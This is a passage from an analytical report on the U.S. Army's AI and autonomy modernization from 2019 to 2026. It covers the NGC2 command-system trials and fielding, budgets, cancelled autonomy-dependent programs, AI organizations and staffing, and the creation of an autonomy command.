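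By August 2026, Welch had told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Army Cyber Command had also assessed the system's defenses during a year of trials. These checks address Chiulli's complaint about outside applications, but scanning code does not by itself stop an authorized user from opening files above their clearance.

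### The July 2026 desert exercise

In late July 2026 the Army took NGC2 back to Fort Irwin for the sixth of its large "capstone" events. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reported about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. This was a much harder test than Yuma because the 4th Infantry Division had to fight an opposing force for nine days in intense heat, with the new system spread across the whole division.

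Officials called the exercise a success on the day it ended. Ellis said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared picture had "really worked" and that commanders could see their own soldiers and where they believed the enemy was, which helped them move forces and direct fire faster. Soldiers in small units told DefenseScoop they found live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful.

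Ellis described the system as "ready, but not done". Soldiers reported that hardware overheated, and some cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They also said that connections failed fairly often and that some applications did not show all the data they needed.

The missing data and lost connections are more worrying than the heat, which better hardware can probably fix. A commander with an incomplete map may decide quickly but badly. After the exercise, the U.S. Army stated that NGC2 had been shown to shorten the time needed to attack targets, but it gave no figures. The exercise therefore supports the claim that a shared picture helps a division, but the size of the gain and AI's share of it remain unknown.

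The Army had also made its main software choice before this test, picking Anduril in June to lead the common data layer and giving Lockheed Martin a supporting role. The exercise could still affect which radios, computers and applications the Army keeps. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, said the Army would "walk away" from equipment that did not perform as advertised.

### Fielding since September 2026

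In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers to replace a network the Army began fielding in 2004. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the data and application layers would follow. The corps is getting better radios and computers before the layers that contain most of the AI. I Corps, which is based in Washington state and focuses on the Pacific, was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October.

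That month Anduril won a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the system to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army also awarded nine companies, including General Dynamics Mission Systems and Onebrief, a total of $93.6 million over one year to build applications that will run on the common data layer (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

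I Corps hopes to field NGC2 throughout its formation by the end of fiscal year 2027, but its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, told reporters on 13 October that the pace depends on "resources available". Ceder (2026) reported in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the Senate was still working on the annual defense bill, and put the Army's 2027 request at $904 million. Axios reported nearly $4 billion for development and delivery. The two figures probably cover different parts of the budget, and the larger one is closer to the four-layer total for 2026.

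The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. When officials discussed annual costs with GAO, they assumed two units a year. At that rate, the Army would equip 12 units from 2027 through 2032, for a total of 13 of the 15 including the 4th Infantry Division. It plans to work on three in 2027, so it could come close to its goal at a slightly faster pace. GAO found that the Army had no schedule of which units would receive the system each year after 2027 and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment alone cost over $1 billion by the Army's estimate. The Defense Department agreed to produce both the schedule and the cost estimate, which GAO wanted to see in the fiscal year 2028 budget request.

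## What the record of programs, budgets and organizations shows

The Army funded its 2019 priorities quickly but did not receive most of the equipment that depended on autonomy. Of five programs for such equipment, it ended three, fell years behind on a fourth and set out to replace the fifth. Its AI organizations lasted longer, although the specialists to staff them came late.

### The money

In its 2019 strategy, the U.S. Army wrote that it had "already realigned over $33B" in its plans for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The Congressional Research Service put planned spending on the Army's six modernization priorities at $57.3 billion, which was $33.1 billion more than in the previous year's plan. Much of the increase came from "Night Court", a budget review that Mark Esper started as secretary of the Army. Army officials said they had eliminated, reduced or consolidated almost 200 older weapon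 systems to free the money.

This large shift was only planned, and Congress still had to approve the money each year. The six priorities also accounted for only 31 percent of the $187.5 billion that the Army expected to spend on research and equipment over the five years. The Army projected that its annual spending on both, adjusted for inflation, would fall by 11 percent between 2020 and 2024, so the priorities would need a growing share of that spending.

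These totals cannot show how much the Army spent on AI, because the Congressional Research Service's breakdown has a line for each priority and one for prototypes, but none for AI. Funding for a robotic vehicle covers its hull and engine as well as its software, and a laboratory's AI research can serve several priorities or none.

The network is the budget line closest to AI-aided command, though it also includes positioning equipment. Planned spending on it rose from $9 billion to $12.5 billion, but its share of planned spending on the modernization priorities fell from 37 percent to 22 percent because the Army added much more for other priorities, especially combat vehicles. The smaller share seems odd in a plan that treats cloud computing as its foundation, though some cloud spending was probably in other accounts.

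### Five programs that depended on autonomy or AI

In the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles could change way Army looks, fights* (2019), an official predicted that robotic vehicles, more than anything else, would "change fundamentally the way we look and the way we fight".

| Signature effort | The promise | Promised date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Autonomous or semi-autonomous "wingmen" for crewed vehicles | Major decisions by FY2023 | Cancelled in 2025 |
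| Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle | A Bradley replacement able to operate without a crew | Fielding from 2026 | Delayed. Renamed XM30 in 2023, with first fielding then planned for about 2029 |
| Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft | A fast scout and attack helicopter that would launch small drones | Fielding in FY2026–2028 | Cancelled in February 2024 |
| Future uncrewed aircraft | A scout drone able to take off without a runway | None in the public strategy | Competition ended in June 2025 in favor of commercial drones |
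| Integrated Visual Augmentation System | Goggles that overlay tactical data on a soldier's view | Fielding in FY2021 | Moved from Microsoft to Anduril in 2025, while the Army began work on a successor |

The Bradley replacement was the first program to suffer a setback. The Army cancelled its request for bids in January 2020, three months after it published the 2019 strategy, and started again with new requirements.

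The headset got further, and Microsoft won a contract in 2021 worth up to $21.9 billion, but soldiers in trials reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) used the program as an example in a study of how the Pentagon's costliest weapons programs had wasted billions of dollars, often without delivering anything troops could use.

Some of these setbacks had causes other than immature AI. Nausea is a problem of optics and ergonomics, and the scout helicopter failed mainly because of cost. The Army also dropped signature programs that had little to do with AI, including a long-range cannon in 2024 and the M10 Booker light tank in 2025.

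### The scout helicopter

The Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft was meant to find and attack targets with more speed and range than the Apache. The Army also planned to make it the first carrier of its air-launched drones, which would fly ahead into enemy air defenses to scout, jam or act as decoys. This made the helicopter one of the most concrete examples of human-machine teaming among the signature efforts.

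In February 2024 a small group of senior Army and Pentagon leaders ended it. The Army had by then spent about $2.6 billion, including the cost of two prototypes. According to GAO's *Future Vertical Lift*, Army officials gave these reasons:

- **Cost.** This was the main one. The Army was also developing a larger transport aircraft, and buying both at once would have used up nearly its entire aviation budget.
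- **A small gain.** The helicopter was only marginally better at reconnaissance than other equipment in development, at a much higher price.
- **Drones.** The war in Ukraine had shown that uncrewed aircraft could do parts of its job more cheaply and with less risk.

The first reason is persuasive because the Army had assumed a flat budget in 2019, and a flat budget could not pay for two new aircraft fleets.

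The third is harder to reconcile with what the Army did next. The Army freed $7.3 billion over five years by giving up the helicopter, delaying a new engine and dropping a helicopter upgrade. About $300 million of that, or 4 percent, went to the new scout drone. Almost two-thirds went to Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, and the rest mostly to barracks and to other priorities of the defense secretary's office. In June 2025, 16 months after giving up the helicopter, the Army also ended the competition for the scout drone, one of the main aircraft it had planned to use instead.

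Army leaders replied that they still needed a long-range scout drone but could buy a better one commercially, because companies outside the traditional defense industry were developing drones faster. This is plausible, and buying commercial drones lets the Army switch models as they improve. But it leaves the Army short of long-range scout drones until enough new ones arrive.

The Army was closing air cavalry squadrons, the helicopter units that scout for a division. The Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2025) recorded that the Army had deactivated seven of them by mid-December 2025. One observer called the loss of their Apaches "a massive reduction in combat power". In language tied to the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, a congressional committee accepted that the Army's changes to its Apache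 fleet would save money but worried about "the lack of details". It wanted a report by 15 February 2026 on which existing technologies could take over the squadrons' reconnaissance role.

The critics' strongest argument is that the Army removed the helicopters before it had to explain to Congress what would replace them, though drones may well do the job better than crewed helicopters.

### AI centers, software and specialists

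The Army's AI work outside the signature efforts began before the 2019 strategy. Esper ordered the Army to create an AI task force in 2018, and it opened at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh early the next year. It later became the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center under Army Futures Command. The center develops AI tools and sends soldiers and civilians to the university for courses ranging from technician training to master's degrees.

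Project Linchpin, which the Army's office for intelligence and sensor programs runs, is meant to be a shared pipeline for developing, delivering and updating AI models. A model that recognizes trucks in drone video, for example, needs labeled images, computers to train on, testing, a secure route to the unit that will use it, and retraining when the enemy changes its camouflage. If every weapons program builds all of that for itself, the Army pays for the same work many times. The Army awarded the first contracts in 2023, to Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat.

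Of all the Army's AI efforts, Linchpin comes closest to filling the 2019 strategy's gap on testing and reliability. Its shared pipeline makes it easier to test each new version of a model in the same way. The pipeline does not determine how reliable a model must be before a commander acts on its output, which is for the Army's leaders to decide.

Staffing lagged further behind. The Army did not announce a career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning until December 2025, six years after the 2019 strategy. Officers could apply to transfer starting in January 2026, and the Army planned to move the first group by the end of fiscal year 2026. The first class of robotics technicians, who help units use autonomous systems, graduated in October 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*).

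The delay matters because "who we are" was one of the strategy's three parts. Before the Army created an AI career field, an officer who had studied AI at Carnegie Mellon could expect to return eventually to artillery or logistics, where promotion depended on other skills. The field gives such officers a reason to stay in AI work, but it is too new to have produced any senior leaders.

### The Army Transformation Initiative

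On 30 April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the Army to restructure its units, merge headquarters and stop buying equipment he considered obsolete. The Army's secretary and chief of staff set out the Army Transformation Initiative in a letter to the force the next day in response.

Hegseth's order had what the 2019 strategy lacked, namely dates for AI and drones:

- drones and other uncrewed systems, including small ones launched from the ground or from aircraft, in every division by the end of 2026;
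- defenses against drones in platoons by 2026 and in companies by 2027;
- AI-driven command systems in headquarters from division level up to theater level by 2027.

The order also called for fewer crewed attack helicopters, with swarms of cheap drones to supplement them, but set no date for this.

According to Defense Daily's *Army's 'Invest To Divest' Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*, the Army proposed $8.9 billion for its transformation initiative in fiscal year 2026 and $4.9 billion in cuts to older or "ineffective" equipment. It planned to buy commercial drones for ten brigades and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, for five.

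Because the targets have dates, they are easier to check than anything on AI in the 2019 text, and they look very ambitious. The 2026 deadline for launched drones was about four years earlier than originally scheduled. In March 2026, GAO reported that the Army planned to field its first air-launched drones in July, which left five months to reach every division.

The 2027 target for AI is looser, because "AI-driven" could describe a headquarters with one planning assistant or one that runs entirely on the new command system, NGC2. The Army could probably meet the first standard, but it cannot meet the second on its tentative schedule, under which the last units get NGC2 in fiscal year 2032.

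Members of both parties in Congress liked the aim but complained about the lack of detail. "We need to see your homework," Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders in June 2025. House appropriators wrote that the Army had not supplied complete budget details, tradeoffs or risk assessments. In a draft report, Rogers's committee criticized an "apparent lack of strategy and vision" for the Army of 2030, 2035 and beyond.

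The Army had published a strategy for 2035 in 2019 and updated it in 2021. Judging by that last complaint, the committee no longer thought the strategy explained what the Army was doing.

The Army secretary reportedly expected the initiative to save $48 billion over five years, but the Congressional Research Service found no consolidated account of savings in the budget request. It also warned that without measures of effectiveness, some might see the initiative as "transformation for the sake of transformation". In August 2026, GAO similarly criticized the Army for lacking a full schedule and a lifetime cost estimate for NGC2.

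### From Army Futures Command to an autonomy command

As part of the initiative, the Army also merged Army Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command, which had been responsible for schools, doctrine and recruiting. The merger, on 1 October 2025, created Transformation and Training Command in Austin, Texas. Most of Army Futures Command's work on concepts, experiments and the design of future units went to a subordinate command, Futures and Concepts Command, under a three-star general.

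A good argument for the merger was that the 2019 strategy treated equipment, doctrine and training as interdependent, while the Army had split them between two four-star commands. But Virginia's members of Congress, whose state was home to the training command, wanted to see the analysis behind the merger. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the Army sent it to them.

The new arrangement lasted a year. In late September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military. On 1 October a memo directed the Army's vice chief of staff to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief and acting chief of staff, did so by renaming Futures and Concepts Command. The renamed command is the Army's component of the Pentagon's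 new command (Myers, 2026, *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*).

Its first job is to develop autonomous units for corps, the level above divisions. Lawrence listed artillery, boats, armored reconnaissance, aerial surveillance and obstacle clearing among the units' tasks. Another type of unit will pair crewed helicopters with drones, so that pilots can use the drones' sensors to find targets beyond the horizon. This revives part of the idea behind the cancelled scout helicopter without requiring a new aircraft.

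In 2019 the Army defined autonomy in its research list as off-road mobility. In 2026 it put autonomy in the name of the command that designs its future force, and LaNeve said the work "goes beyond drones" to every function of warfighting.

It is less certain how much has changed besides the name. The command keeps the units that its predecessor oversaw, including the Army's main research organization and its medical research. When LaNeve presented the command in October, the Army had not said who would lead it. This is the organization's third form in little more than a year. LaNeve tried to reassure companies that might worry about the upheaval, telling them, "We are not walking away from modernization" (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*).

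### "How the Army Fights"

The same month, LaNeve issued new guidance on how the Army would use land power in future wars, and the Army is now aligning its purchases, units and training with that guidance. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), he wrote that technology will extend the Army's reach but that "war remains a human contest of wills", in which judgment and discipline matter. He added that soldiers "remain our decisive advantage".

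The U.S. Army wrote in its 2019 strategy that it had always relied on well-trained soldiers and that complex new technology made "that reliance all the greater". It did not present machines as a substitute for soldiers in either 2019 or 2021. In August 2026, LaNeve wrote in *The Army Azimuth* of "pairing our human ingenuity and judgment" with autonomy and AI. This is a fair summary of the Army's position throughout.

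The demand for speed also remains. LaNeve warned that constant observation and deadlier weapons "compress decision time", so the Army must "sense, decide, move, and strike faster". This is in tension with the emphasis on judgment, and the foreword affirms both without assigning any particular decision to a person or a machine.

The larger change is in how the Army describes the state of the technology. In 2019 it treated AI and autonomy as research topics. By 2026 it wanted them to "reach formations at scale", with command systems and supplies that keep pace. In the same passage it listed what it had fielded since 2022, including long-range missiles, air defenses, rifles and optics, and a better network. After this list, it described robots and AI as work that "continues". By the Army's own account, the more conventional parts of the 2019 plan had progressed further than the parts that relied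 on AI.

### The strategies, money and the war in Ukraine

Some of what the Army did after 2019 would probably have happened without the strategy. The clearest way to identify those actions is to look at when each program started and who ordered it.

The signature efforts can more easily be credited to the modernization drive of 2018 and 2019 than to the 2019 strategy, because the Army chose them together and moved money to them during that drive. The Army began the Bradley replacement in June 2018 and named it "optionally manned" that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2019). The Carnegie Mellon task force also predates the strategy. For these programs, the strategy confirmed decisions the Army had already made. Project Convergence is a better example of a result of the strategy, since Army Futures Command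 created it afterward to test the strategy's central idea.

The 2025 targets and the 2026 autonomy command are consistent with the strategies but offer little evidence of their influence. Both followed orders or announcements from the secretary of defense, who had his own reasons for wanting drones and AI quickly. Linchpin and the AI career field are somewhat stronger evidence. They fit the strategies' aims, but any army that used AI would have needed something like them.

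The war in Ukraine is the main rival explanation. Army leaders told GAO that the war had "fundamentally changed aerial reconnaissance", and they used it to justify replacing scout helicopters with drones. The war has also changed doctrine. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Updating Doctrine Development Strategy to Keep Pace With Drone Threats*, the Army's main field manual on operations now directs units to make first contact with the enemy using sensors or small uncrewed systems. The Army has also been writing separate guidance on small drones.

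More recent fighting with Iran has added to the pressure. Simkins (2026), in *'Noticeable shift in warfare'*, noted that a Patriot interceptor can cost 114 times as much as the Shahed drone it shoots down. That ratio gives the Army a strong reason to buy cheap systems regardless of its strategy.

But the war cannot explain everything, because the Army already wanted to pair crewed and robotic vehicles in 2018 and tested AI-aided targeting in Arizona in 2020, well before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It also cancelled the scout helicopter mainly because of the budget. The war better explains which robots the Army chose and how fast it wanted them. In 2019 the Army planned to spend years developing its own robotic vehicles and aircraft, but its budget request for 2026 included off-the-shelf drones for ten brigades.
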